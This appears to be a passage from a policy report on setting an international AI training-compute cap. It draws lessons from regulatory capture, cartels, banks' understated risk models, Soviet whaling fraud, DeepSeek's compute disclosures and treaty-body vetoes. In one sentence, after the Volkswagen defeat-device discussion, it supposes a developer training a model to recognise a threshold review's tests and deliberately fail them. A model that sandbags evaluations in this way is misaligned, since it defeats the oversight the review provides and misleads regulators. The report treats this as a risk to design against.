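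A second response to the shortage is to hire people away from developers into well-paid public posts. They would bring recent knowledge and would no longer have a developer to please. The SEC data are mildly encouraging, since lawyers who came from private firms were no more lenient than their colleagues. The obstacle is matching private pay. A patent examiner with two years' experience earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a newly qualified patent attorney in a private firm can earn up to $160,000. The pay gap between an international body and a leading AI developer would probably be far wider. Knowledge of training methods also goes out of date, so the body would need to keep recruiting, and some of its staff would return to industry.

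Divestment, the sale of shares before taking up a post, addresses a third part of the problem, the expert's financial stake in the decision. Consider an expert with $2 million of shares in a developer, 20 times the level at which the FDA used to exclude people automatically. If lowering the cap would cut the company's value by a fifth, voting for it would cost him $400,000, more than most panel fees could offset. Selling the shares first removes that cost, but shares in private companies can be hard to sell quickly, and an employee who leaves may forfeit those he has not yet earned. A panel that wants such people may have to compensate them or let them advise without voting during a transition. Divestment also does nothing about an expert's friendships in the industry, the assumptions he shares with it, or the prospect of returning to it.

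### From drug votes to a compute cap

Drug panel members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors showed no significant bias, perhaps because a rival often loses when the FDA approves a drug. This is the most encouraging finding from the drug panels, but also the least likely to apply to compute caps, because rivals under a common cap mostly want the same thing, a low estimate of efficiency gains (see section 2). An expert who consults for three developers may therefore have a stronger interest in a loose cap than one who consults for only one. A tie to a developer that gains from a tighter cap would be an exception, but such developers are probably rare.

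The way a panel combines its members' opinions also affects how much harm a biased minority can do. An FDA committee votes yes or no, so a few biased votes usually don't change the result. A threshold panel, however, has to produce a number. Suppose 11 of 13 members estimate the gain at 10x and two estimate it at 3x. The geometric mean is 8.3x, which sets the cap about 20% too high. The median is still 10x and would stay there until seven members gave the low figure. When honest estimates are spread out, biased members also move the median, but less than they move the mean.

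A threshold panel would cast too few votes for anyone to prove or rule out a modest bias from its voting record. Researchers would need roughly 440 votes from each group, by the usual statistical standards, to confirm a gap as large as the one in the FDA data (69% against 60%). A panel of 13 that voted once a year, with half its members tied to industry, would take nearly 70 years to produce that many. The panel would therefore have to adopt its conflict-of-interest rules in advance, based on evidence from other fields.

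The revolving-door studies concern decisions about one firm at a time, such as whether to grant its patent. An analyst who lowers an efficiency estimate helps every developer, so no single company owes him much and he has less motive to do a deliberate favour. But the patent examiners were lenient even towards firms that might have hired them, and for an AI analyst that group could include every major developer.

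Government scientists are a further difficulty, because the rules tested in medicine and finance deal mainly with money from companies. A physicist at a national laboratory who has no shares, no consulting work and no plans to leave would satisfy the EU's ban. But if his government wants its own developers to stay ahead, he may be under more pressure to report a low figure than anyone from industry.

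## Documented cases of concealed technical progress and false reporting

Conflict-of-interest rules apply to the people who interpret a review's data, but they don't address false data submitted to the review. The best-documented cases of hidden or slanted technical information concern car emissions, bank loans and whaling. Only the carmakers held back good performance, as a developer under a compute cap might. Banks and Soviet whalers understated unfavorable figures, but those figures were used to set limits they had to obey, as a developer's would be.

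### Carmakers that agreed not to compete on cleaner exhausts

Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group colluded over technology for cleaning diesel exhaust from 25 June 2009 to 1 October 2014, according to the European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021). The technology can remove most of the harmful nitrogen oxides from a car's exhaust by injecting a urea solution, sold as AdBlue. Using more AdBlue makes the exhaust cleaner, but requires more frequent refills or a bigger tank.

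The companies held regular technical meetings. The law firm Ashurst lists what they settled there: the size of AdBlue tanks, the distance a car should travel between refills, and a common understanding of average consumption. These quantities are linked, since

average consumption = tank size ÷ distance between refills

To take invented numbers, a car with a 16-litre tank refilled every 16,000 km can use at most one litre of exhaust-cleaning fluid per 1,000 km. The agreed tank sizes and refill distances therefore limited how thoroughly a company that kept to them could clean the exhaust. In its statement, reproduced by EUbusiness, the Commission calls cleaning beyond the legal requirement "over-fulfilment". The talks removed each company's uncertainty about whether its rivals would attempt it.

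The European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875,189,000. Volkswagen had to pay close to €500 million and BMW close to €375 million, as DW reported in *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities* (2021). Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel, according to EU Reporter's *Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million for restricting competition in emission cleaning*. Volkswagen also applied for leniency, according to Autovista24's *Emissions-cartel manufacturers fined by European Commission* (2021).

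The effect on the cars' emissions is unknown. The Commission classed the conduct as an infringement "by object", so it did not have to prove any effect. BMW Group maintains in *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers* that it always built tanks well above the agreed sizes and that the Commission acknowledged this. The Commission also dropped a charge about particulate filters for lack of evidence, according to DieselNet's *European Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million for colluding on urea-SCR technology* (2021).

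The Commission found that the cartel had restricted competition to do better than the law required. It did not find that the cartel had weakened an emission standard. The EU had set the Euro 6 limit for nitrogen oxides in 2007, two years before the collusion began. The cartel could have influenced later limits if officials judged what was feasible from the cars on sale, but that is conjecture.

The cartel was separate from Volkswagen's better-known "cheat device", software that cleaned the exhaust properly only when it recognised an official test. Claimants in a later English case alleged that there were 40 devices and that about seven of them recognised the test, according to a July 2026 judgment (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2026). The rest, they said, were settings that happened to work well in test conditions and much less well on the road. A developer could similarly depress its results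 in a threshold review by training a model to recognise the review's tests and fail them, which would be strong evidence of intent, or by tuning it for work that the tests do not cover, which would look like an ordinary commercial choice.

### The American case of 1969

American carmakers had faced a broader accusation half a century earlier. The Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association for conspiring to eliminate competition in developing and installing pollution-control equipment, according to the court's opinion on vLex. The government claimed they had been "hindering and delaying" such devices since 1953, according to Time's *Autos*. Federal officials had encouraged the companies to cooperate on the problem.

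After eight months of negotiation, the companies accepted a consent decree, a court order that both sides agree to. They paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing. The decree barred them from sharing confidential information on emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators on safety and emission standards, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982). In 1981 the Justice Department agreed not to renew the decree, but a judge withdrew his approval of that agreement because the parties had skipped a required procedure.

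The ban on a united front makes the American case more like a threshold review than the European one, because the government evidently feared that the companies' joint position would affect the standards themselves. No court ever tested whether the companies' conduct delayed or weakened any American standard. Environmental Law Reporter's *In Re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1976) records that 22 states, along with cities and individuals, sued over the alleged 16-year conspiracy, and that an appeal court dismissed the suits. The plaintiffs had already conceded that they were not trying to prove any specific delay, according to a ruling in Hall Approved's *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*.

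If a panel sets the cap by the highest gain anyone demonstrates, hiding gains works only if every developer does it (see section 2). The European cartel shows that three rival groups can coordinate their restraint for five years, and only a handful of developers train the largest AI models. But such an arrangement can end when one member confesses, as Daimler did. Under European rules the first company to confess can escape a fine, so each member has to worry that another will confess first. A treaty body that could not fine anyone could not use immunity from fines to encourage confessions.

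### Banks that estimate their own risk

Banks lend out mostly other people's money. Regulators require them to fund part of each loan with capital, which is money from shareholders, so that shareholders absorb the losses if borrowers fail to repay. Capital is expensive, so banks would like to hold less of it. Under the international rules known as Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, a large bank may use its own statistical models to work out how much it needs. A model estimates the probability that a borrower will default within a year, a formula turns that probability into a risk weight, and then

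required capital = loan × risk weight × 8%

A bank must hold €800,000 of capital against a €10 million loan with a risk weight of 100%. If the bank's model makes the borrower look safer and the weight falls to 50%, the bank must hold only €400,000. Supervisors approve each model before a bank may use it, and banks must check their models every year. A threshold review that relied on developers' own efficiency estimates, subject to inspection, would work in much the same way.

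The new method's introduction in Germany allowed a good test of whether these estimates were honest. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied 1,603 banks, of which 45 adopted the method. Supervisors approved it one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years a company might have loans from two of these banks. Both had to estimate the company's probability of default, but only one bank's estimate affected its capital. Because that probability depends on the borrower, the two estimates should have been similar.

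Risk estimates for the same borrower were 22% to 29% lower at the bank where the estimate affected required capital. If the other bank put the borrower's risk at 0.38%, the median, this bank would report between 0.27% and 0.30%. The lower estimates reduced required capital by 12.5% to 17.5%.

The banks' estimates were also lower than the actual default rates. Had the banks used the actual rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital, or about €80 billion instead of €46 billion. Estimates that did not affect capital did not have the same downward bias. Banks also charged higher interest in the portfolios they reported as safer, so their loan officers were apparently aware of risk that the models understated.

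The financial crisis is unlikely to explain the shortfall. The unforeseen defaults it caused should have affected both estimates for a given borrower, and the pattern persisted when the German economy recovered. The approval process should also have reduced the shortfall, because banks had to start with the models that performed well. The bias was largest at banks that were short of capital, which had the most to gain from it.

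Behn and colleagues stress that their paper is not about outright fraud. Banks did not significantly lower their estimates for existing borrowers when a portfolio moved to the new method. But by 2010, models underestimated defaults by about one percentage point more on loans made in the year after the reform than on loans made in the year before it. A bank can get this result without falsifying anything, by lending to companies whose risk its model happens to underestimate. The bias was also stronger under the version of the rules that left more of the estimating to banks.

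*Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) made a similar comparison in the United States using syndicated loans, which several banks make jointly to one borrower. Banks with less capital reported lower risk for the same loan, especially when the loan was large or risky or the borrower was hard to assess. Their risk estimates also tracked the loan's interest rate less closely. In an earlier version, *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (2014), the gap across a bank's whole portfolio reached one percentage point.

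This is the section's most useful evidence for a compute cap, because it measures a distortion that regulators had inspected and accepted. If developers understated a true gain of 10x by the same 22% to 29%, they would report 7.1x to 7.8x. The cap would be 28% to 41% too high after one annual review and 2.1 to 2.8 times too high after three. AI developers might understate their figures by more or less than banks do, but they would have at least as much room for judgement. Researchers detected the banks' distortion because German rules required banks to report the estimates that did not count along with those that did. An efficiency review would rarely have such a neutral estimate for comparison.

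### Soviet whaling data

The International Whaling Commission (IWC) began work in the late 1940s and set limits on how many whales its members could kill. It relied on each government to report its own fleets' catch. The Soviet Union was a member from the start and sent in false figures from 1948 onwards. Ivashchenko and Clapham, in *Too Much Is Never Enough*, reconstructed the true catch from formerly secret industry reports and interviews with whalers and biologists:

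| Whales killed by Soviet fleets | Reported | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Humpback, Antarctic | 2,710 | 48,721 |
| Southern right, Antarctic | 4 | 3,368 |
| All species, Antarctic | 185,768 | 338,336 |
| All species, North Pacific | 169,615 | 194,177 |

Altogether the Soviet Union left out about 177,000 whales, a third of its total catch.

To meet the production targets in the state plan, whaling fleets took protected species, calves and nursing mothers, and the government hid this from the IWC. Crews that met their target earned a bonus of 25% to 60% of their salary. They killed more whales even though planners often set the next target at the level the fleet had just reached, which the ratchet effect predicts would lead crews to hold back. Whaling jobs paid unusually well, and the fleets could easily replace most workers who fell short, so crews had to put the current target ahead of next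 year's.

False data changed at least one rule. In the North Pacific, Soviet fleets killed large numbers of undersized female sperm whales and reported most of them as males. The IWC concluded that whalers were taking too many males, so it lowered the minimum legal length from 11.6 to 9.2 metres to encourage them to catch the smaller females, which were in fact the depleted group.

In the early 1960s, the International Whaling Commission (IWC) asked three independent scientists to assess Antarctic whale stocks. Every other country's records showed whales getting smaller and harder to find, while the Soviet figures followed no pattern, so the scientists left out most of the Soviet data. The IWC then cut the Antarctic catch limit from 15,000 blue whales, or the equivalent in smaller species, to 9,000 and later to 4,500. False reports from one member did less damage in the Antarctic, where the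 scientists had several other sources and were free to discard the bad one, than in the North Pacific, which had no such assessment.

The lower limit did not restrain the Soviet fleets, which had a quota of less than 1,000 units in 1968–69 and took 2,674. Other members had plenty of reasons for suspicion by then:

- The Soviet Union had doubled its Antarctic fleets from two to four while accepting a quota that two could have filled.
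- Other whalers had seen its ships hunting out of season.
- Two tags that researchers had fired into humpbacks came back from Soviet fleets, which said they had found one in a sperm whale and the other in a fin whale.
- Humpback numbers off eastern Australia and New Zealand collapsed within a few years, and the whaling stations there closed.

Soviet delegates kept voting for strict whaling limits, and in 1960 Norwegian whalers thought this was because the Soviet Union ignored the limits itself and valued them as a restriction on its competitors. A state could support a low compute cap for the same reason, so its support would be poor evidence of compliance.

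Nobody formally accused the Soviet Union. The whaling convention had no procedure for reporting another member's violations, and Norway feared that an open accusation would drive the Soviet Union out. Members discussed putting international observers on the ships. A secret Soviet report from the early 1960s estimated that 60% of the Antarctic catch was illegal and predicted that observers would end the illegal whaling. The observers went aboard only in 1972, after a seventeen-year delay. Even then, the Soviet Union and Japan supplied the observers for each other's ships while the Soviet Union was selling whale meat to Japan. Some falsification continued with the observers' knowledge.

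The false reporting became public after the Soviet Union dissolved. IFAW's *Commercial Whaling* (1994) reports that Alexey Yablokov, an adviser to the Russian president, told a conference in Texas in November 1993 that much of the Soviet whale catch data had been invented. Several Soviet biologists had kept the real records at some personal risk and helped correct the figures.

*Stretching the truth*, by Clapham and Ivashchenko, compared the corrected lengths of sperm whales killed by one Soviet fleet with the lengths Japan had reported from the Southern Hemisphere in the same years. Before 1972, only 153 of the 5,536 females that the Soviet fleet killed were of legal length. The comparison showed that Japanese whalers had falsified the lengths they reported.

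### How the concealment ended

The four cases differ in how long the conduct lasted, who exposed it and what happened to those responsible.

| Case | Motive | Duration | Means of discovery | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European carmakers | To avoid competing on cleaner exhausts | 5 years | Daimler confessed | €875 million |
| American carmakers (alleged) | To avoid competing on pollution control | 16 years | Justice Department lawsuit | Ban on the conduct, no fine |
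| German banks | To hold less capital | At least until the data end in 2012 | Researchers compared estimates | None |
| Soviet whaling | To meet production targets | About 30 years | Disclosure by a Russian official after the Soviet collapse | None |

The body that set the limit did not establish the truth in any of these cases. Competition authorities pursued the carmakers, academic economists studied the banks, and the IWC learned the scale of the Soviet catch from Russia. Insiders supplied the decisive evidence in the European car case and in whaling, but only once they had something to gain or less to fear. The table cannot include cases that are still secret, so its durations may understate how long concealment typically lasts.

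The one large fine came nearly seven years after the cartel ended. Such delays make penalties less of a deterrent. If a developer faces a one-in-five chance of a €500 million fine in seven years, the expected fine is equivalent to about €51 million today at an interest rate of 10%. The developer might willingly pay that much for a looser cap.

### What AI developers disclose about compute

Under a compute cap, a false training figure would serve the same purpose as the false catch report. Developers currently publish few training figures. DeepSeek is one exception, and the dispute over its figures shows how far outsiders can check them.

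DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model from which it built R1, said that training took 2,788,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, at an estimated cost of $5,576,000, or $2 per chip-hour. Willison, in *DeepSeek v3*, points out that Meta had used 11 times as many chip-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B on a similar amount of text. Many people doubted that such a good model could have cost so little.

Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* tests the figure with a rule of thumb:

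training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

V3 uses 37 billion parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) at a time, and DeepSeek reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens (fragments of text). The result is about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek's account implies 2.66 million chip-hours for this stage, so each chip would have to perform about 3.4 × 10^14 operations per second. That is only about a third of the speed MIRI assumes for an H100, which has the same computing power as an H800. Epoch AI considers the stated cost plausible and, if anything, high.

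A weakness of the check is that the number of training tokens comes from DeepSeek alone, although anyone can count V3's public parameters. If the company had trained on twice as much text, the FLOP would double, and the published model would not clearly reveal it.

SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* estimates that DeepSeek had access to about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. It puts total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate them, which is much more than the figure DeepSeek gave. The two are compatible because DeepSeek gave only the rental cost of one training run, whereas SemiAnalysis priced a whole stock of chips. DeepSeek shares those chips with High-Flyer, its parent investment fund, and they are also used for trading, research and answering users' queries.

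In September 2025, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed paper that put the cost of training DeepSeek's R1 at $294,000. The paper's January version had not included this figure, according to CTV News' *China’s DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the $294,000 is in addition to the roughly $6 million spent on the underlying model.

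TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* reports that training R1 took 80 hours on 512 chips. That is about 41,000 chip-hours, or $82,000 at the earlier price of $2 per chip-hour. At that price, $294,000 would pay for 147,000 chip-hours, so the 80 hours can cover only part of the work. A threshold review would need to specify which stages of development a declared figure includes.

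Most of the dispute concerned money, which matters little to a compute cap. The FLOP count does matter, and a developer could be tempted to misreport it in either direction. Overstating it keeps the cap high (see section 1). Understating it hides a run that exceeded the cap, but also makes the developer's methods look more efficient, which supports a lower cap next year. DeepSeek's critics suspected the company of understatement.

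Outsiders have much less information about closed developers, which do not release their models for download. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that training its foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million, but by September 2025 the company had not given detailed figures for any release, CTV News reports. Altman's statement gives no upper limit on the cost, and the amount of FLOP a given sum buys depends on the price and speed of the chips. At DeepSeek's price and chip speed, $100 million would buy about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. At twice the price and half the speed, it would buy a quarter of that.

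When developers of closed frontier models don't publish compute figures, researchers must estimate them from indirect evidence or leave those models out. Either choice weakens the efficiency studies that a threshold review would rely on, including those published in 2026. If the most efficient developer publishes nothing, these studies' estimates won't reflect its methods until a developer that does publish catches up.

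### Secrecy from rivals and concealment from regulators

A closed developer has a commercial reason to keep its compute figures secret, since they could help rivals work out its methods. No international cap exists yet, so this secrecy cannot be an attempt to loosen one. It becomes concealment from a regulator when the developer is required to report a figure and withholds or alters it. The Soviet catch reports clearly meet this test. The European carmakers do not, because no law obliged them to tell regulators how clean a diesel could be. The banks are a borderline case, because they supplied every figure the rules required but the figures were too low.

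The closest AI example is the suspicion that DeepSeek hid some of its chips. In documents released with the *Nature* paper, DeepSeek acknowledged for the first time that it owned Nvidia A100s, which it said it had used for experiments with a smaller model. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports that American officials had earlier suspected it of holding H100s without authorisation. Nvidia confirmed that the H800s used for R1 had reached DeepSeek before export restrictions applied to them. If DeepSeek did hide other chips, it probably did so because of export controls, and hiding them would have made its methods look better than they were.

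Under a cap, commercial secrecy and concealment would be much harder to separate. A developer that refused to show inspectors its code could sincerely cite trade secrets while also benefiting from the looser cap. The bank studies suggest looking for a difference between figures that affect the limit and figures that do not. If a developer uses one efficiency estimate to plan its training runs and submits a lower one to the review, trade secrecy cannot explain the gap.

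No case of a state hiding algorithmic efficiency gains appears to be on the public record. This is weak evidence that it has not happened, because no treaty yet requires states to report such gains and so no state has had the chance to file a false report. The Soviet case also suggests that proof could take a long time to emerge, since 45 years passed between the first false reports and Yablokov's speech. Illegal whaling left traces that other countries could see, such as ships out of season and whaling stations with nothing to catch. Foreign governments may be able to estimate a state's computing power from its data centres and chip purchases, but they would learn very little from these about how efficiently it trains AI models.

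## How blocking coalitions have delayed stricter limits in treaty bodies

A government that wants a loose compute cap can disclose its developers' efficiency gains, accept everything the review finds, and still refuse to lower the cap. The effect of that refusal depends on the reversion point, the rule that applies if the deciding body fails to agree.

### What a refusal leaves in place

In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978), Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal model an agenda setter who makes a proposal that voters either accept or reject. If they reject it, they get a default outcome called the reversion point. The more voters dislike the reversion point, the more the agenda setter can ask for. Romer and Rosenthal later tested the model on school budgets in Oregon, where the law fixed the level of spending if voters rejected a school board's budget.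 In some districts that level was too low to keep the schools open, so the board could win approval for more spending than most voters wanted.

In a threshold review, the technical body sets the agenda and the governments vote. Suppose the body wants to cut the cap from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP, and a government with a veto would prefer 8 × 10^23. If a failed vote leaves the old cap in place, the government will reject any cap further from its ideal than the old one. The old cap is 1.25 times its ideal, so the lowest cap it will accept is its ideal divided by 1.25, or 6.4 × 10^23. If a failed vote instead automatically lowers the cap to 10^23, the body gets what it wants by proposing nothing, even though the government's preferences are the same.

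If deadlock keeps a cap of 10^24 unchanged for three years while efficiency grows 3x a year, a run at the cap has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times the intended effective compute. The table compares this with two caps that decline automatically, and shows the results if the true gain is 10x.

| If governments cannot agree | Cap after three years | Effective compute at the cap, true gain 3x a year | Effective compute at the cap, true gain 10x a year |
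|---|---|---|---|
| The cap stays the same | 10^24 | 27 times the intended level | 1,000 times |
| The cap falls threefold a year | 3.7 × 10^22 | As intended | 37 times |
| The cap falls tenfold a year | 10^21 | 1/37 of the intended level | As intended |

When a cap is fixed, supporters of a cut must persuade everyone who holds a veto. If the cap instead falls automatically on a schedule, that burden moves to anyone who thinks the schedule too harsh, so deadlock favours the strict side. The schedule can be as wrong as any other estimate, and a government that wants a very tight cap can block a relaxation that the evidence supports.

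Treaty proposals have paid more attention to how often governments should meet than to blocking coalitions. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes a proposal for parties to review the threshold in Geneva at least once a year, and cites other researchers who want revisions as often as every couple of months. Frequent meetings shorten the delay only if governments agree on a stricter limit.

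Export controls have had both kinds of reversion point. During the Cold War, Western governments coordinated their controls through a committee called CoCom. A member generally needed every other member's approval to sell a sensitive listed item to the Soviet bloc. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced CoCom in 1996, lets each member decide on its own sales but requires consensus to change the common list.

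The effect of Wassenaar's consensus rule depends on whether a technology is already on the control list. An unchanged speed limit for computers became stricter as computers got faster (see section 3), so deadlock suited members who wanted to keep the controls. When a technology is not yet on the list, deadlock means there is no common control. Agreement on new entries became difficult after Russia, a member, invaded Ukraine in 2022. In 2024 the United States and several allies bypassed the group by adopting similar national controls on quantum computers and advanced chipmaking equipment. They could do this because they made much of the equipment themselves.

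### White asbestos and the Rotterdam Convention

The Rotterdam Convention, in force since 2004, governs trade in hazardous chemicals but does not ban them. Once its parties list a chemical in Annex III, each country states whether it will accept imports, and exporting countries must respect that decision. A committee of experts checks whether a chemical meets the listing criteria and, if it does, recommends listing it. The parties then decide by consensus.

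Chrysotile, or white asbestos, causes cancer. Parties to the Rotterdam Convention agreed in 2006 that it met the criteria for listing, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025), but they have still not listed it. In 2011, Canada, Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Vietnam objected, while Australia, Chile and the EU were among those in favour (Insurance Journal, 2011). Chemistry World's *Chrysotile will not be added to Rotterdam Convention's list of hazardous substances* describes how a handful of countries blocked the listing again at the eighth conference. In May 2025, six parties opposed it, and the conference moved the item to the agenda of its next meeting.

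Canada, which had mined and exported asbestos, dropped its opposition to listing chrysotile in 2012, after its last mines had stopped work. The timing suggests that its objection had more to do with trade than with the science. Chrysotile still was not listed, because under a consensus rule supporters of a limit have to win over every objector.

The convention has grown from 27 listed chemicals to 56, and many of the delays eventually end. The parties agreed in 2015 that one formulation of the pesticide fenthion met the criteria, and they listed it in 2025. But a delay that long would make a compute cap ineffective, because ten years of growth at 3x a year would multiply the effective compute of a run at the cap by about 59,000.

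Both sides have tried to change the rules. In 2023 supporters of listing proposed a new annex for chemicals that the consensus rule had kept off the existing one. The proposal fell narrowly short of the three-quarters majority it needed. In 2025 Kazakhstan, one of the objectors in 2011, proposed letting the conference close an item and drop it from the agenda if three ordinary meetings had failed to complete it. Kazakhstan withdrew the proposal after a debate. The change could have ended discussion of a chemical after three failures to agree, so objectors would no longer have had to defend their position at each conference.

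### Krill and protected areas in the Antarctic

The Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR), which regulates fishing in the Southern Ocean, has 27 members and decides by consensus. In 2009 it committed to a network of marine protected areas. Seventeen years later there are two, with five more proposed, according to conservation groups quoted in The Ritz Herald's *Antarctic Commission Ends Hobart Meeting Without New Marine Protected Areas*.

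China and Russia have been the main opponents of new marine protected areas in Antarctic waters. Campaigners told the Taipei Times (2014) that the two countries had blocked proposals that year for East Antarctica and the Ross Sea, which most members supported. They accepted the Ross Sea area in 2016, after its sponsors shrank it and limited it to 35 years, but have accepted none since. In 2022 they blocked three areas supported by the EU, the United States and 23 other countries, according to The Independent's *Russia, China block plans for Antarctic marine protections*. They vetoed proposals again in 2024 and 2025, and in October 2026 they stopped a 456,000-square-kilometre area near the Antarctic Peninsula, UA.News' *CCAMLR fails to agree on marine protected areas and krill rules* reports.

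The rules for krill, the small crustaceans that penguins and whales eat, are more instructive because they include two limits that differ in what happens when members fail to agree. One caps the yearly catch in the Atlantic sector at 620,000 tonnes and has no expiry date. The other, introduced in 2009, spread that catch over several areas so that boats would not empty the waters around feeding colonies, but it needed periodic renewal. In 2024 China and Russia blocked the renewal and the rule lapsed (Bloom, Press and Goldsworthy, 2024, *China and Russia Threaten a Fundamental Principle of the Antarctic Treaty*).

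In the following season, boats took about 58% of their krill catch, roughly 360,000 tonnes, from the area around the Peninsula. The lapsed rule would have allowed 155,000 tonnes there. According to CCAMLR's *Report of the Forty-fourth Meeting of the Commission* (2025), the Scientific Committee found that catches this high could not have occurred under the old rule and called a replacement urgent. An association of krill companies had promised to keep to the old distribution voluntarily, but some CCAMLR members pointed out that this had not happened. Governments failed to agree on a replacement in 2025 and again in 2026.

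The 620,000-tonne limit stayed in force through the same meetings. China has pushed to lift it, and Norway proposed larger catches in 2026, but any increase needs consensus, and Chile said it would not support one without the protected area near the Peninsula. The fleets reached the limit in August of both 2025 and 2026, and the season closed early. Deadlock under the consensus rule therefore preserved this limit, which had no expiry date, after ending the one that did. A compute cap with no expiry date would likewise stay unchanged on paper, but it would become looser in effect every year.

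CCAMLR also has a fishery where deadlock favours closure. Boats may not take toothfish around South Georgia until members agree on a catch limit, and Newsinfo's *Криль оказался между сетями и запретами* describes the fishery as closed since 2023. Russia insists on an international survey first, and a British proposal for new catch limits failed in 2026. But a strict default restrains only governments that respect it, and Britain licensed boats to fish there in 2022 after an earlier deadlock.

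### How the Montreal Protocol avoided the veto

Under the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, no single party can veto tighter limits on the chemicals it already covers. The parties try to reach consensus, but if they fail, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the change if they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The change then binds every party, including those that voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it. In practice, the parties have settled such changes by consensus, but an objector negotiates differently when it knows that the others could outvote it.

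The parties used this procedure twice for methyl bromide, a gas that farmers use to kill pests in soil. In 1995 they agreed that developed countries would stop using it by 2010, and in 1997 they moved the date forward to 2005. From then on, the reversion point was zero. A country whose farmers had no workable alternative could ask for a yearly exemption, which an expert committee would assess and the parties would approve or refuse.

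Users of methyl bromide won long delays under the Montreal Protocol. The United States wanted exemptions for 2005 equal to more than a third of its 1991 consumption. The parties could not agree in late 2003, so they held an extraordinary meeting in March 2004 and allowed the country about 35%. American growers kept receiving exemptions, in shrinking amounts, until 2016. Use of the chemical to treat goods for quarantine and before shipping never had an end date and remains legal.

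Under the treaty, the other parties could have refused, and American farmers would have had to stop. But the United States might have let them continue without permission, which would have damaged the treaty more than an exemption did. A large country can therefore get concessions even when the reversion point is against it. But the exemptions shrank because their supporters had to ask again each year. The same pressure would apply to the exemptions in MIRI's draft (see section 1) if they expired annually.

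### Obstruction before the vote

A veto at the final meeting is the most visible form of obstruction. Chrysotile is a clear case because the parties accept that it meets the criteria and the objectors block only the decision.

Governments can also contest the recommendation. In 2025, Argentina, Ecuador, Guatemala and Iran opposed listing the pesticide iprodione, arguing that it did not meet the criteria, although the expert committee had found that it did. In the Antarctic, the convention requires the best scientific evidence available, but Russia wants CCAMLR's rules to say that this evidence must also be sufficient to justify a protected area. Most members consider "sufficient science" a subjective standard. The sponsors of the East Antarctic area have revised their proposal in response to comments for 12 years. In a threshold review, an equivalent tactic would be to demand that the panel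 narrow its range of estimates before anyone cuts the cap.

Obstruction at the evidence stage is less visible still. The following examples all come from the two treaty bodies:

- The EU offered to pay for an independent review of CCAMLR's performance in 2025. By its account, a single member's opposition stopped it.
- Russia blocked a stricter standard for tagging toothfish, which scientists use to estimate how many there are, and asked for more analysis first.
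- A dispute among Central and Eastern European countries in 2025 meant that the region put forward no new experts for the Rotterdam committee.
- The chair of that committee complained that it had fewer meeting days than it needed and a growing backlog, as the Rotterdam Convention (2025) records in its draft report.

Lack of money explains some of this, and nobody has shown that the dispute over experts was meant to slow the committee. More seriously, a government that can threaten its critics' experts may not need a veto to delay limits. Ukraine told the 2025 CCAMLR meeting that Russia had imprisoned Leonid Pshenichnov, a biologist who had served in Ukraine's delegation for decades, on charges related to his scientific work for the delegation. Several delegations called for his release.

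Majority voting removes the veto only from the final decision, so obstruction can move to an earlier stage, as it did at the World Trade Organization. Since 1995, its rulings in trade disputes have been adopted automatically unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject them. The United States objected to how the appeals body worked and from 2017 blocked the appointment of new judges. Since December 2019, the body has had too few judges to hear a case. A compute treaty would be open to the same tactic if it removed the veto over cuts but let either government block the appointment of a Director-General.

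These records name governments, and seldom the companies behind them. They are good evidence of delay, but they rarely show whether it was capture.

### Objections with some merit

Developing countries that opposed listing pesticides in 2025 said that their farmers had no affordable alternatives and that food supplies were at risk. Supporters replied that a listing is not a ban, and one cited a study that found no conclusive evidence of an effect on prices or trade. That reply would not work for a compute cap, which is a ban. A cap that has fallen for years would also affect far more than the leading developers. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP on H100 chips costs between $20,000 and $60,000, depending on how fully the developer uses the chips. Universities and small companies in many countries can afford that, and their governments could fairly ask what they would get in return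 for giving up such runs.

Distrust of the data can be sincere too. China argues that the surveys behind the East Antarctic proposal contain too little data to show later whether the protected area has worked. Some members add that CCAMLR reviews fishing rules every year but a protected area only once. Estimates of algorithmic efficiency are worse than most fisheries data, and American organisations produced many of the published ones. A Chinese delegate who distrusted them would have good reason to ask for better evidence. But while the panel collects that evidence, algorithms keep improving, which in effect loosens the cap.

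Lowering the cap may also set one side back much more than the other. A government whose developers have the most chips gives up the most, while one whose developers are efficient but short of chips may lose little (see section 2), so it is hard to predict whether Washington or Beijing would be the one to resist a cut.

One way to judge an objection is by what would resolve it. China and Russia dropped their objections to the Ross Sea protected area after its sponsors changed the proposal, which counts in the two countries' favour. In 2026 China proposed a protected area of its own, but it also wanted a new definition that would limit the size and duration of such areas and allow fishing in them. Russia has asked CCAMLR to suspend discussion of all new areas until members agree on new rules, which requires consensus, and no evidence about a particular area could meet that demand.

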